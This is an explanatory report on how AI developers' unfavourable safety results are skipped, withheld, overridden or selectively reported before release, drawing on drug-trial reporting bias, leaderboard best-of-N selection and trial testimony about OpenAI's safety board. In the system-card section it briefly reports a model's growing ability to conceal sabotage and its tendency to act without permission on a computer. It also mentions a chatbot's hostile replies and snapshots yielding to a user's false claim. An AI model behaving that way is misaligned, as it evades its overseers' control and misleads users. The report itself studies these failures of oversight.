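# Withheld and Overridden Safety Results in AI Release Decisions

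## How a model reaches release, and where safety evidence can drop out

Companies that build large AI models test each new model before they offer it to the public. A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do something harmful, such as help a novice make a chemical weapon; whether it tends to behave harmfully, such as by deceiving its user; or whether the safeguards around it work. The safety evidence for a release consists of these results and the reasoning based on them. Someone at the company then makes the release decision, which is the decision to make a particular version of the model available to outside users.

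Some unfavourable safety results never reach the person who decides whether to release a model. Others do but don't change the decision, and the public may not hear of either kind. Since 2022, disputes over such results have arisen at OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, among other developers. These disputes are easy to confuse, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how a model gets from training to users.

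*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists gradual release, access for selected users and access through the developer's own servers among the options for releasing a model. It also notes that developers often use their newest systems internally first, and that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about public releases.

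### From training to approval

Training produces a series of snapshots, which are saved copies of the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour). Developers train the promising ones further, teach them to refuse certain requests, and end up with a few candidates, testing along the way. More than 100 outside testers spent several months on snapshots of GPT-4o at different stages of safety work before its 2024 launch, according to OpenAI's account in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. For one check on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic drew 1,000 test transcripts from a mixture that included two partly trained snapshots as well as the final model, according to a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. So the evidence for a release usually comes from several versions of a model, but users get only one.

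A capability test estimates the most a model could do in the wrong hands, so a high score is unfavourable. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, found that developers' safety policies commonly include an intention not to underestimate a model's capabilities. A safeguard test measures how well refusals and filters resist attempts to get round them. A developer's safety framework is a published set of rules that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards and approvals. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys a model that reaches the "High" capability level.

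No executive can read thousands of transcripts, so the staff who ran the tests condense them. Amazon's framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces in part, describes how test results reach senior leaders. Reviewers look at the results during the launch process. If a result exceeds a critical threshold, the testing team reports it to senior leadership in a document addressed to the head of the model's development team, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leaders then review the evidence on safeguards as part of a "go/no-go decision". The duty to report covers results above the threshold, so whether leaders hear of a result just below it depends on what the launch reviewers pass on.

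Some developers now also prepare a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Unlike a table of scores, a safety case lets readers inspect the reasoning. But Ziosi and colleagues warn that it cannot rule out risks nobody has thought of and may create a false sense of safety. In its own account of its process, the November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI describes safety cases as a new step. It also describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before it is released to outsiders.

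The next step is approval, and the people who give it may not be the ones who know the evidence best. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, so a leader who rejects it breaks no rule. A committee of the board oversees the result. OpenAI (2025) wrote in an update on its voluntary commitments that this committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved.

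### Promotion to production

Promotion to production is the technical step that moves a model version from testing to the systems that serve users. It is separate from human approval, and in many software tools it takes a single command.

Engineers keep candidate models in a registry, a central catalogue. MLflow, a widely used open-source registry, numbers the models registered under each name in order, starting with version 1. In an older edition, each version could also carry a stage label of Staging, Production or Archived. To promote version 3, an engineer ran a command that specified the model's name, the number 3 and the word "Production", but no test result. According to ZenML, which makes related software, MLflow 3 replaces the labels with aliases, which are movable names such as "champion". The software that serves users loads whichever version has the "champion" alias, so moving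 the alias changes which version users get.

The data company Snowflake tells customers in its documentation that they promote a version simply by making it the default, "perhaps after it meets your model scoring or performance evaluation workflow requirements", so the evidence is optional in that set-up.

Companies can add controls. Comet's *Manage a registered model* describes a registry in which ordinary members must ask a workspace owner to approve a change of stage, so each promotion has a named approver. Databricks' *Manage model lifecycle in Unity Catalog* describes central control over who may do what to a model. MLflow's *Model registry & deployment* advertises an audit trail of who approved each change and when. Such a trail is useful after a dispute, but the name and time do not show what the approver had read.

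A release gate goes further and blocks promotion until someone has supplied and approved specified evidence. The most important part of its design is how it treats missing evidence. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) describes a gate for systems that answer questions from a company's documents. In that gate, a leak of personal data blocks promotion even if someone has mistakenly set the check for it to "observe only". Under its "no implicit pass" rule, missing evidence can lead to manual review or a verdict of "not evaluable", but never to promotion. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), which concerns a small research model, has a simpler rule that counts any unmeasured check as failed. Under the opposite default, where a model passes unless someone objects, leaving out a test has the same effect as passing it.

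These are general-purpose and research tools, and their checks mostly concern quality. They show how a gate can work, but not how OpenAI or Google have set up theirs.

### The tested version and the released version

The gate in *The Frontier Must Grow* includes one check that bears directly on safety evidence. The model answering requests must report the candidate's digest, a short string that identifies the exact file, and its answers must match the candidate's earlier ones on at least 75% of up to eight test tasks.

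Such a check is needed because a test result belongs to one set of weights in one set-up. Further training can weaken a refusal that held in earlier tests. Engineers can also change the filter that screens requests, or the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, without changing the weights, and users then get a system that nobody tested. Unless the released version is identical to the tested one, someone has to argue that the old result still applies.

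*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models and found that none published enough for an outsider to verify that the model being served was the one in the safety documents. For instance, OpenAI's document for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but customers call dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and OpenAI did not specify in that document which dated version it had tested. The Chinese developer DeepSeek kept one model name in service for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. The study covers only what companies make public, and one person did the scoring while a co-author audited the evidence. The obstacle does not seem to be technical, since the hosting company Replicate already identifies each model by a digest that customers can record and compare later.

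Anthropic came closest of the nine, stating in its document for Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot. However, some of its dangerous-capability figures are the highest score across several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. This is good practice as long as readers are told, because tests of a model that refuses every question about pathogens reveal little about its knowledge, and users sometimes find ways past refusals. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, asks developers to name the exact versions they tested and the safeguards active at the time.

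### The system card

At or around release, the developer usually publishes a system card (sometimes called a model card), which describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 covers training, the release decision process and the safety level that Anthropic assigned. It also reports increases in the model's ability to conceal sabotage and in its tendency to act without permission when operating a computer. Anthropic says none of this reached a level that affected its deployment assessment, but readers can disagree with that judgement because Anthropic published the findings.

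Readers cannot see what a card leaves out. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models, from tests of all kinds. For 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one party had reported a result. If that party is the developer and it leaves out an unfavorable result, there is usually no second report to reveal the gap.

### Five failures

Suppose a developer has a test of whether a model gives working instructions for making a nerve agent, and a rule that a review board must consider the result before release. This process can fail in five ways.

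1. Nobody tests the released version. Staff run the test on a snapshot from March, and the company releases one from May after further training.
2. The company skips the required review. The test is complete, but the model goes out two days before the board meets.
3. Someone withholds the result from the people deciding. The model gave working instructions, and the project lead leaves this out of the summary.
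4. The people deciding override the result. They read that the model gave working instructions, and they approve the release.
5. The company withholds the result from the public. The people deciding saw it, and the system card does not mention the test.

One release can involve several of these failures. A gate can catch a missing test or a skipped review. It is much weaker against a misleading summary, because it relies on what staff enter, and it cannot stop an executive who can waive it.

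An override can be disclosed and even reasonable. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a small Tamil language model whose developers fixed their selection rule in advance and then found that no snapshot satisfied it. Several snapshots failed on a single identity item because they accepted a user's false claim that they had earlier called themselves Gemma, a Google model. The developers waived that item, picked one of those snapshots, and recorded the failure as the released model's. The stakes were low, but the record is exemplary. The case is also unusually easy to classify because the rule came first. When a developer has set no threshold beforehand, the same decision can be described as overriding the result or as judging it tolerable.

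### What counts as suppression

In the strict sense, "suppression" means that someone knew of a result and kept it from people who should have had it. McCaslin and colleagues cite two cases from other industries. Volkswagen deliberately manipulated emissions data and testing for its diesel cars, and the drug company Merck purposely obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. Both accusations depend on intent, and establishing intent normally takes internal records or testimony, which a critic of an AI company doesn't have if they have only the system card.

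A missing public report can mean that a developer ran no test, ran one and withheld the result, or has not published it yet. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that surveyed developers, that it reports outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", so some findings may stay private. Withholding details is sometimes justified. A detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could help an attacker, so McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving such details to an independent third party, whose statement then appears in the report. Because seven of the nine companies they examined publish safety figures, Abraham and Bucknall do not infer from the gaps they found that companies do no serious testing.

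None of this excuses the developer. Silence is not evidence that a test took place either, and only the developer could settle the matter by publishing. A developer can also report selectively, publishing the favourable results from a set of tests and leaving out the rest. Readers may then overrate the model's safety even though every published number is correct.

Most of the pressures behind these failures are ordinary. McCaslin and colleagues describe teams testing under intense time pressure on aggressive commercial schedules. Another Anthropic model wrote in a review that the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.7 had been put together under time pressure, and Anthropic broadly agreed with the review, according to the website All Things How. Competition is another pressure. OpenAI reserves the option to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable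 safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. A manager whose promotion depends on shipping also has a reason to interpret a borderline result favorably. In a November 2026 lawsuit, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California alleges that OpenAI's internal culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability".

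## How missing results mislead a decision: drug trials, a chatbot leaderboard and a worked example

A review board can read every result it receives, do its arithmetic correctly and still approve a dangerous model, because someone else chose which results to send. An invented case with round numbers shows how large the error can be.

### Five tests, two results

Before any testing, the board puts the chance that a new model is unsafe at 20%. The developer then runs five tests. An unsafe model fails each test 60% of the time and passes 40% of the time, while a safe model fails 10% of the time and passes 90% of the time. This model passes two tests and fails three. The project lead sends the board only the two passes.

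Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence. For each possibility, multiply its starting probability by the chance of seeing the evidence if that possibility were true. Then divide the figure for "unsafe" by the sum of the two figures. The board, which knows only of two passes, calculates:

- Unsafe: 0.20 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.032
- Safe: 0.80 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.648
- Chance that the model is unsafe: 0.032 ÷ (0.032 + 0.648) = 0.047, or about 4.7%

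Someone with the full record carries on from the same two figures and multiplies in the three failures:

- Unsafe: 0.032 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.006912
- Safe: 0.648 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000648
- Chance that the model is unsafe: 0.006912 ÷ (0.006912 + 0.000648) = 0.914, or about 91%

If the board's rule is to release any model with less than a 10% chance of being unsafe, it releases this one. The board wrongly assumed that the two tests were the only ones, though the numbers it was given were accurate and its calculation was correct.

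The missing results also matter more than the visible ones. A pass multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.44. A failure multiplies them by 0.6 ÷ 0.1, or 6, so one failure slightly outweighs two passes. When a test rarely raises false alarms, a failure is strong evidence that the model is unsafe, and a project lead with a launch date has a clear incentive to leave it out.

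Suppose the board also learns that the developer ran five tests. If it knows that the project lead forwards every pass, the three missing results must be failures. The board then arrives at 91% without seeing any failed results.

Suspecting that results are missing is a poor substitute for knowing how many tests were run. A board might know that the lead forwards only passes but think it equally likely that the developer ran two tests or five. An unsafe model would pass exactly twice with probability 0.16 if there were two tests and 0.346 if there were five, which averages 0.253. For a safe model the figures are 0.81 and 0.008, which average 0.409. Bayes' rule then gives about a 13% chance that the model is unsafe, which is still far from the truth even though the board has allowed for concealment.

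A list of tests fixed before testing begins protects the decision because it lets readers count the missing results. It works less well when results can be missing for innocent reasons. Suppose one pass in ten goes missing along with the failures, because of a confidentiality clause or a late report. The probability that a given result is missing is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64 for an unsafe model and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 for a safe one. Two passes and three missing results now give a 65% probability that the model is unsafe. If half of all passes go missing, that probability falls to 13%. The list therefore needs a rule that someone must account for every entry, whether the model passed, failed or never took the test.

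The calculation rests on two assumptions that real tests meet only roughly. It treats the error rates as known and the tests as independent, meaning that once we know whether the model is safe, the result of one test doesn't help us predict the result of another. The table shows what happens when these assumptions change.

| Change to the example | Chance of "unsafe" after the two passes | Chance of "unsafe" after all five results |
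|---|---|---|
| No change | 4.7% | 91% |
| The three failed tests always agree with one another, so they count as one | 4.7% | 23% |
| Each test flags a safe model 30% of the time | 7.5% | 40% |
| The starting chance of an unsafe model is 1% | 0.2% | 30% |

The independence assumption is probably the weakest. Tests of one model may share prompts or grading software, and three failures with a common cause are much weaker evidence than three independent ones. The error rates are also hard to measure, because that requires models whose safety is already known. In every row, though, the board that sees only the passes ends up below its starting estimate, while the board that sees every result ends up above it. Hiding results would be harmless only if the tests flagged safe and unsafe models equally often, in which case they would provide no information about safety.

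### Antidepressants in the journals and in the regulator's files

Researchers have measured the effect in medicine for one group of drugs, because a regulator held the complete list of trials. As *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* explains, companies must register in advance every trial they intend to use to win approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Researchers can therefore find an unfavourable trial in the agency's records even if no journal published it.

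In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared those records with the published literature. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* reports that they used 74 trials, with 12,564 patients, of twelve antidepressants that the FDA had approved between 1987 and 2004. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials favourable, and 37 of those were published. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. *Reporting bias in medical research* recounts that 22 of these went unpublished and 11 appeared in articles that conveyed a favourable outcome. Readers could recognise the remaining three as unfavourable.

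A doctor who read all 51 published trials would have counted 48 successes, or 94%. In the FDA's files, 38 of 74 trials were successes, or 51%. The drugs also looked stronger in the published articles, where the overall effect size (the standardised difference between drug and placebo) was 32% larger than in the FDA's data.

The gap varied by drug. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* measures it in the other direction, as the drop from the published figure to the FDA's, and gives a range from 10% for fluoxetine (Prozac) to 41% for nefazodone. Counting missing trials would not have revealed the drop for fluoxetine, because all of that drug's trials had been published. The drop must come from the articles themselves, some of which reported analyses selectively.

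Readers could not easily have detected the problem from the journals either. Statisticians often look for missing trials with a funnel plot, which graphs each trial's result against its precision. If small, unfavourable trials are missing, the plot tends to look lopsided. On visual inspection, the published trials showed no such pattern for any of the twelve antidepressants.

The missing results misled doctors and patients who chose treatments based on the published evidence. They did not mislead the FDA, which had the whole record when it approved all twelve drugs. Someone reading a system card that omits a test is in the same position as those doctors and patients.

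### How far registration has worked

Most jurisdictions now require researchers to register a clinical trial's methods and analysis plan with a regulator and obtain approval before the trial starts, according to *PREP-Eval*, a proposed protocol for AI evaluations (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026). Registration records that the trial exists before anyone knows the results. It also fixes the primary outcome, the measure used to judge whether the trial succeeded.

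Registration has only partly solved the problem of missing results. All 74 trials in Turner's comparison were already on the FDA's register, but 23 were not published. Investigators can use a register to identify missing results, but someone has to do the checking, and a separate rule has to require publication.

Publication of unfavourable trials seems to have improved. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* added 31 trials of newer antidepressants to Turner's 74. Across all 105, 52 of the 53 favourable trials were published, compared with 25 of the 52 unfavourable ones. If the status of the older trials had not changed, subtracting Turner's figures leaves 11 of the 16 newer unfavourable trials published, or 69%, compared with 39% of the older ones. The sample is small, and these figures don't show whether registration or something else made the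 difference.

Even published trials were not always reported honestly. In ten of the 105 trials, the published article presented an unfavourable result as favourable by omitting outcomes or swapping the primary outcome with a secondary one. (Turner's team had counted 11 such cases in the smaller set, so the two studies must have used different criteria.) Another five unfavourable trials were published with abstracts that concluded the treatment was effective. Researchers could identify the ten switched trials only by comparing the articles with the FDA's reviews.

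Companies can also obscure a result without omitting it. The review *Shortcomings of Trials Assessing Antidepressants in the Management of Irritable Bowel Syndrome* cites a finding that 41.1% of studies with negative results appeared only in pooled analyses, while 96.3% of those with positive results were published as separate articles. An AI developer could similarly obscure a model's poor handling of one kind of harmful request by publishing only an average across twenty kinds, if the model handles the other nineteen well.

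### Twenty-seven variants and one score

A developer can also get a flattering score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. The clearest evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard founded in 2023. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site converts millions of these votes into a score for each model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents.

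In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the leaderboard's organisers let some companies test several unreleased variants at once and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In a sample of contests from January to March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private variants that Meta tested before it released its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google. They found another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for image tasks, for a total of 43. They found none from academic laboratories, and inferred that the organisers had told only certain companies about the option.

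To see why this biases the score, suppose all 27 variants are equally good. Each measured score is the true quality plus some noise, because a different set of visitors would have voted differently. If the noise follows a bell curve, each score has about a 2.3% chance of landing more than two standard deviations (the usual measure of scatter) above the true quality. The chance that at least one of 27 independent scores does so is 1 − 0.9772²⁷, or about 46%. On average, the highest of the 27 is almost exactly two standard deviations too high. The best of two equal variants averages 0.56 standard deviations too high and the best of ten averages 1.54, so most of the increase comes from the first few extra tries.

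Singh and colleagues tested this on the live site in March 2025 by submitting two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the organisers that the copies were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four models from other companies or laboratories would have ranked between them. The margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlap heavily, as expected for identical models. A company that could publish only the higher score would have gained four places by luck.

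If those margins are the conventional 95% intervals, one standard deviation of noise is about 11 points. The highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants would then land, on average, a little over 20 points above its true score.

Real variants differ in quality, and choosing the better one is ordinary engineering. Two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both looked strong in internal tests but scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. Some of that gap may be real. A company can check by testing the chosen variant again on fresh votes, because only a real advantage is likely to persist.

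The paper's simulated estimates are less reliable than its experiment. It gives the gain from testing ten variants as about 100 points in one place, and the gain from testing twenty as about 50 in another. These figures cannot both come from the same simulation, because the expected maximum never falls as the number of variants increases. The direction of the bias still follows from the mathematics, but its size for Meta is unknown because the researchers had no access to the private variants' scores.

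Several authors, including the first, work at Cohere, which submits its own models to the leaderboard, and the paper discloses this. Their inquiry began when one of those models seemed to be getting too few contests. They suggest the problems may have built up through a series of design choices and concessions to large companies, and do not accuse the organisers of bad faith. They also accept that private testing has legitimate uses. Their main remedy is to publish every submitted score permanently, including those of private variants, and to set a public limit on such variants, for example three at a time for each company.

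Chatbot Arena measures which answers people prefer, not whether a model is safe, and the study does not show that Meta or Google withheld a safety result. But the same arithmetic applies to safety tests. Suppose 27 variants each give a harmful answer to 5% of dangerous requests, and the developer tests each on 400 such requests. The lowest rate measured among them will typically be about 3%. If the system card gives only that figure, readers will think the model considerably safer than it is. Reporting the highest score on a dangerous-capability test has the opposite effect. When Anthropic does this across several snapshots, as it did for some tests of Claude Opus 4.7, any luck in the maximum makes the model look more dangerous, which errs on the side of caution.

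### Proposals to report what is missing

Guidance for AI testing now explicitly covers selective reporting. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a team that runs three trials and publishes only the one with a positive result. Carro and colleagues see the same commercial incentive to report selectively in AI as in drug development. They found very little information in recent system cards from some of the largest developers about whether those developers had run tests they did not report. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) similarly write that public information rarely reveals "whether negative findings were softened or withheld".

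Some of the proposed remedies are simply questions about unreported tests. The checklist that Reuel and colleagues published with their database of results includes the question "Was the evaluation run on any previous model versions and not reported?" Another item covers what legal or strategic constraints limited publication and how the evaluators dealt with the risk of unreported tests. These are candidate items, which the researchers are putting to experts in the hope of reaching a consensus, and no developer has to answer them. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that journals and conferences have reviewers ask how many configurations the researchers tried. If Chatbot Arena had required an answer to that question, readers would have known to discount a score that was the best of 27.

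Another approach limits how a claim can be used when its evidence stays hidden. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, require an inventory of the safety claims in each paper. Authors who cannot share their evidence even in confidence could still describe what they found, but could not use it to claim that a model is below a danger threshold or that the evidence supports its release. The rule is sensible for scientific papers, but system cards don't go through a conference, so developers could ignore it when writing them.

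Outsiders can also benefit from knowing only that a test took place. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers having outside evaluators announce the developer, purpose and dates of a review but none of its findings. In the worked example, this would amount to telling the public how many tests were run. The public could draw only a weak inference from that, because good and bad reviews would produce the same announcement.

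### Commitments made before the results

The proposals closest to trial registration ask evaluators to commit to a plan before they know the results. In Carro and colleagues' protocol, a team sets out its goals, tests and planned analysis, then deposits the plan in a time-stamped repository before collecting data. At the end, the team files a report explaining every departure from the plan, including any planned test it did not run. The team can publish the plan or share it only with a review board or another trusted party. The private option matters for tests involving weapons.

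A team could cheat by running the tests first and registering the plan afterwards. Carro and colleagues argue that public registration discourages this, because reviewers may ask for changes to the plan, and a team that already has its results cannot easily make them. They illustrate the protocol with six cases, five applied retrospectively to existing studies and one hypothetical. These cases show that the forms can be filled in, but do not show whether the protocol changes anyone's behaviour.

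*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) reports a small study in which machine-learning practitioners registered a plan for a sample prediction exercise and were then interviewed. Several might have produced biased estimates of their models' performance if they had not kept to the plan. None of the participants had a product launch depending on the result.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) addresses p-hacking, the practice of trying one analysis after another until something looks significant. It has researchers register their protocol before the model they will test exists, so they cannot have seen its results. For this study, the researchers first ran 11 configurations on each of 14 existing models. On March 25, 2026, they registered their full protocol, along with rules for which future models would count. They then applied it to six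 later models, with the first, Grok 4.20, as the formal test and the other five as follow-ups. The eligibility rules matter as much as the date because they stop researchers from waiting for a model that produces the result they want.

A developer could register its safety tests in the same way, but it would have to do so early. By the week before launch, the staff already know from earlier snapshots which tests the model tends to fail.

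A developer can make such a commitment and still keep its plan private. The checklist from Reuel and colleagues mentions publishing a hash of the plan, which is a digest of the kind that identifies a model's weights. The developer publishes the hash before testing and shows the plan to an auditor afterwards. The auditor recomputes the hash to check whether anyone has changed the plan since.

A developer could cheat this scheme by publishing the hashes of ten different plans and later revealing only the one that its model happened to satisfy, which is best-of-N selection again. A single register of every commitment for a given model, similar to the drug regulators' registers, would expose the other nine. A hash proves only that the plan is unchanged, so someone still has to check that the tests took place and that the results are genuine.

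Practice is far behind these proposals. In the database that Reuel and colleagues compiled, 0.0% of entries link to a plan registered in advance. That probably understates the practice a little, because the database draws on leaderboards and published scores, where such links seldom appear. Carro and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, already registers its evaluations in advance. According to NIST (2026), the US standards agency, a US government centre for AI standards released draft guidance on automated benchmark tests for public comment early in 2026. The draft compares writing down criteria in advance to scientific preregistration, according to *prml tamper evident pre commitment for ai evaluation claims*. That source is a funding pitch whose author is developing a tool for such commitments and so has an interest in the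 comparison.

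## OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, 2022–2023: reviews skipped or disputed

A required review, like a registered test plan, protects a decision only if people comply with it. OpenAI and Microsoft had an early requirement that a joint Deployment Safety Board review new models before release. Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor and used its models in Microsoft products. Two disputes about the board came up in May 2026 in a federal court in Oakland, California, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft. Musk co-founded OpenAI, and his company xAI now competes with it.

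### What the safety board had to review

Microsoft (2023) described the safety board in a paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit. Microsoft and OpenAI set up the board's processes in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds. A model that reached a threshold had to go to the board before its first release or "downstream deployment", which would include use in a product such as Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Staff prepared documents on how they had identified, measured and managed the model's risks, drawing where appropriate on outside evaluations and on attempts to provoke harmful behaviour. After the joint review, Microsoft also ran its own safety review of each product.

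According to Microsoft, the safety board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4. This board was separate from OpenAI's board of directors, which oversaw Altman. Microsoft's description doesn't include the safety board's members or a voting rule, so it is unclear who could block a release or what happened when Microsoft and OpenAI disagreed. OpenAI has since set up other bodies, including a Safety and Security Committee.

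### GPT-4 in India

In late 2022 Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India, reportedly before the safety board had cleared it. OpenAI did not release GPT-4 to the public until March 2023. The best evidence for the date of the test is a user's complaint of 23 November 2022, reported by Fortune (2023), about hostile replies from "Sydney", Microsoft's code name for its chatbot. The complaint shows that the chatbot was running by then, though the user could not have known which model was producing the replies.

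Microsoft's account of the test has changed. In early 2023 a spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, based on "earlier models". That may well be true, but it does not establish which model Microsoft was testing there two years later. Another spokesperson, Frank Shaw, told The New York Times that the India tests did not involve GPT-4. After The New Yorker published an investigation in 2026, Microsoft confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to the Indian news site Madhyamam. But the claim that the test lacked clearance rests on The New Yorker's reporting and on people who were at OpenAI.

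According to Madhyamam's summary, OpenAI advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway, but OpenAI's leadership was unaware of the test at the time. These claims are hard to reconcile, though perhaps more junior staff raised the objection. Tasha McCauley, one of OpenAI's directors, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. If Altman knew about the test by then, he withheld the skipped review from the board, but otherwise the failure lay with whoever should have told him.

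Microsoft's paper for the summit describes extensive testing of the Bing chatbot before a "limited release preview" but leaves out the Indian users who had the chatbot before the preview. A British official who relied on this account would have had no reason to suspect that anyone had bypassed the safety board.

### What OpenAI's directors heard

The directors did not know about the India test, and they also believed that the safety board had approved more enhancements to GPT-4 than it had. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told them in winter 2022 that it had approved three "somewhat controversial" ones. Helen Toner, another director, later learned that it had approved only one. This does not show that the other two reached users without approval.

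At the trial, former director Shivon Zilis described a similar problem with ChatGPT, released in November 2022. According to The Standard, she testified that the directors "voiced extreme concern" about its release "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so her testimony should be treated with some caution. Her complaint was about communication with the board, and ChatGPT could have passed a safety review without the directors hearing of it.

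The jury saw McCauley's video deposition on 7 May 2026. According to a courtroom report in Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, she said OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the directors informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. Fortune (2026) lists both McCauley and Toner among the witnesses. Both had been on the board that dismissed Altman in November 2023 for being "not consistently candid" with it, though he returned within days.

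OpenAI's directors, like the review board in the worked example, could judge only the information they received. If the chief executive is their main source of information about safety reviews, the directors cannot easily tell whether a review was completed or skipped.

### Murati's testimony

The most direct evidence about an attempt to avoid the safety board comes from Mira Murati's video deposition, which the jury saw on 6 May. Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer until she left to found a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab. Peters (2026) reported on the deposition for The Verge in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*.

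Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go to the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no". She had checked with Jason Kwon, who headed the legal department at the time, and she sent the model for review.

Murati was testifying under penalty of perjury, and she heard Altman's statement herself. But she depended on Kwon for what the lawyers had decided, so his account would be the natural check on that point. It also matters whether Altman lied or was mistaken. Peters wrote that Murati had accused Altman of lying, while Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, wrote that he had "incorrectly" told her of the clearance. A chief executive can misunderstand legal advice, and checking the advice would reveal the error but not necessarily his intent.

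Murati's interests are mixed. She runs a competitor, but she also testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive in 2023 and had pressed the directors to justify his dismissal more fully. Field (2026) judged in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that the trial exhibits mostly confuse Murati's own story. That criticism concerns her part in the dismissal, though, rather than the narrower claim about legal clearance.

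### Whether GPT-4 Turbo went out unreviewed

The New Yorker identified the model in Murati's account as GPT-4 Turbo, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, shortly before the directors dismissed Altman. If The New Yorker is right, Murati's testimony was that the safety board did review GPT-4 Turbo.

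Musk's lawyer Steven Molo gave a different version, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. According to Piedmont Exedra's courtroom report, Molo presented this to an expert witness, David Schizer, as one of the facts he expected to prove. Schizer answered on the assumption that it was true, so his testimony is not evidence that it happened.

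Business Insider's report of McCauley's testimony conflates GPT-4 Turbo with the India launch, although the India test took place about a year before OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo. A similar mix-up might explain Molo's version, in which Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a review. It could combine Microsoft's release of GPT-4 to users without clearance with Altman's alleged statement that GPT-4 Turbo needed no clearance. This is a guess, but reporters did make mistakes in covering this trial. The Reuters story in The Standard reports that Murati accused Altman of "creating chaos", while Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that she said this of Musk.

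Murati's account deserves more weight than Molo's, because she was describing her own actions under oath and he was stating his client's case. On the present evidence, Altman told her the model could skip the review, and she did not let it. It is still unclear whether the safety board finished its review before the launch, which a dated record from the board would settle, and whether The New Yorker named the right model, which the full deposition might settle.

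### Altman's reply and the verdict

When Altman testified on 12 May, Musk's lawyers used evidence from Murati, Toner and others to attack his credibility, and he replied, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*). That reply describes his character in general and does not explain what he told Murati about the legal department. OpenAI argued more broadly that Musk had sued mainly to undermine a competitor (Bloomberg). The company also called three experts to rebut Schizer's evidence on how a non-profit should be run (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

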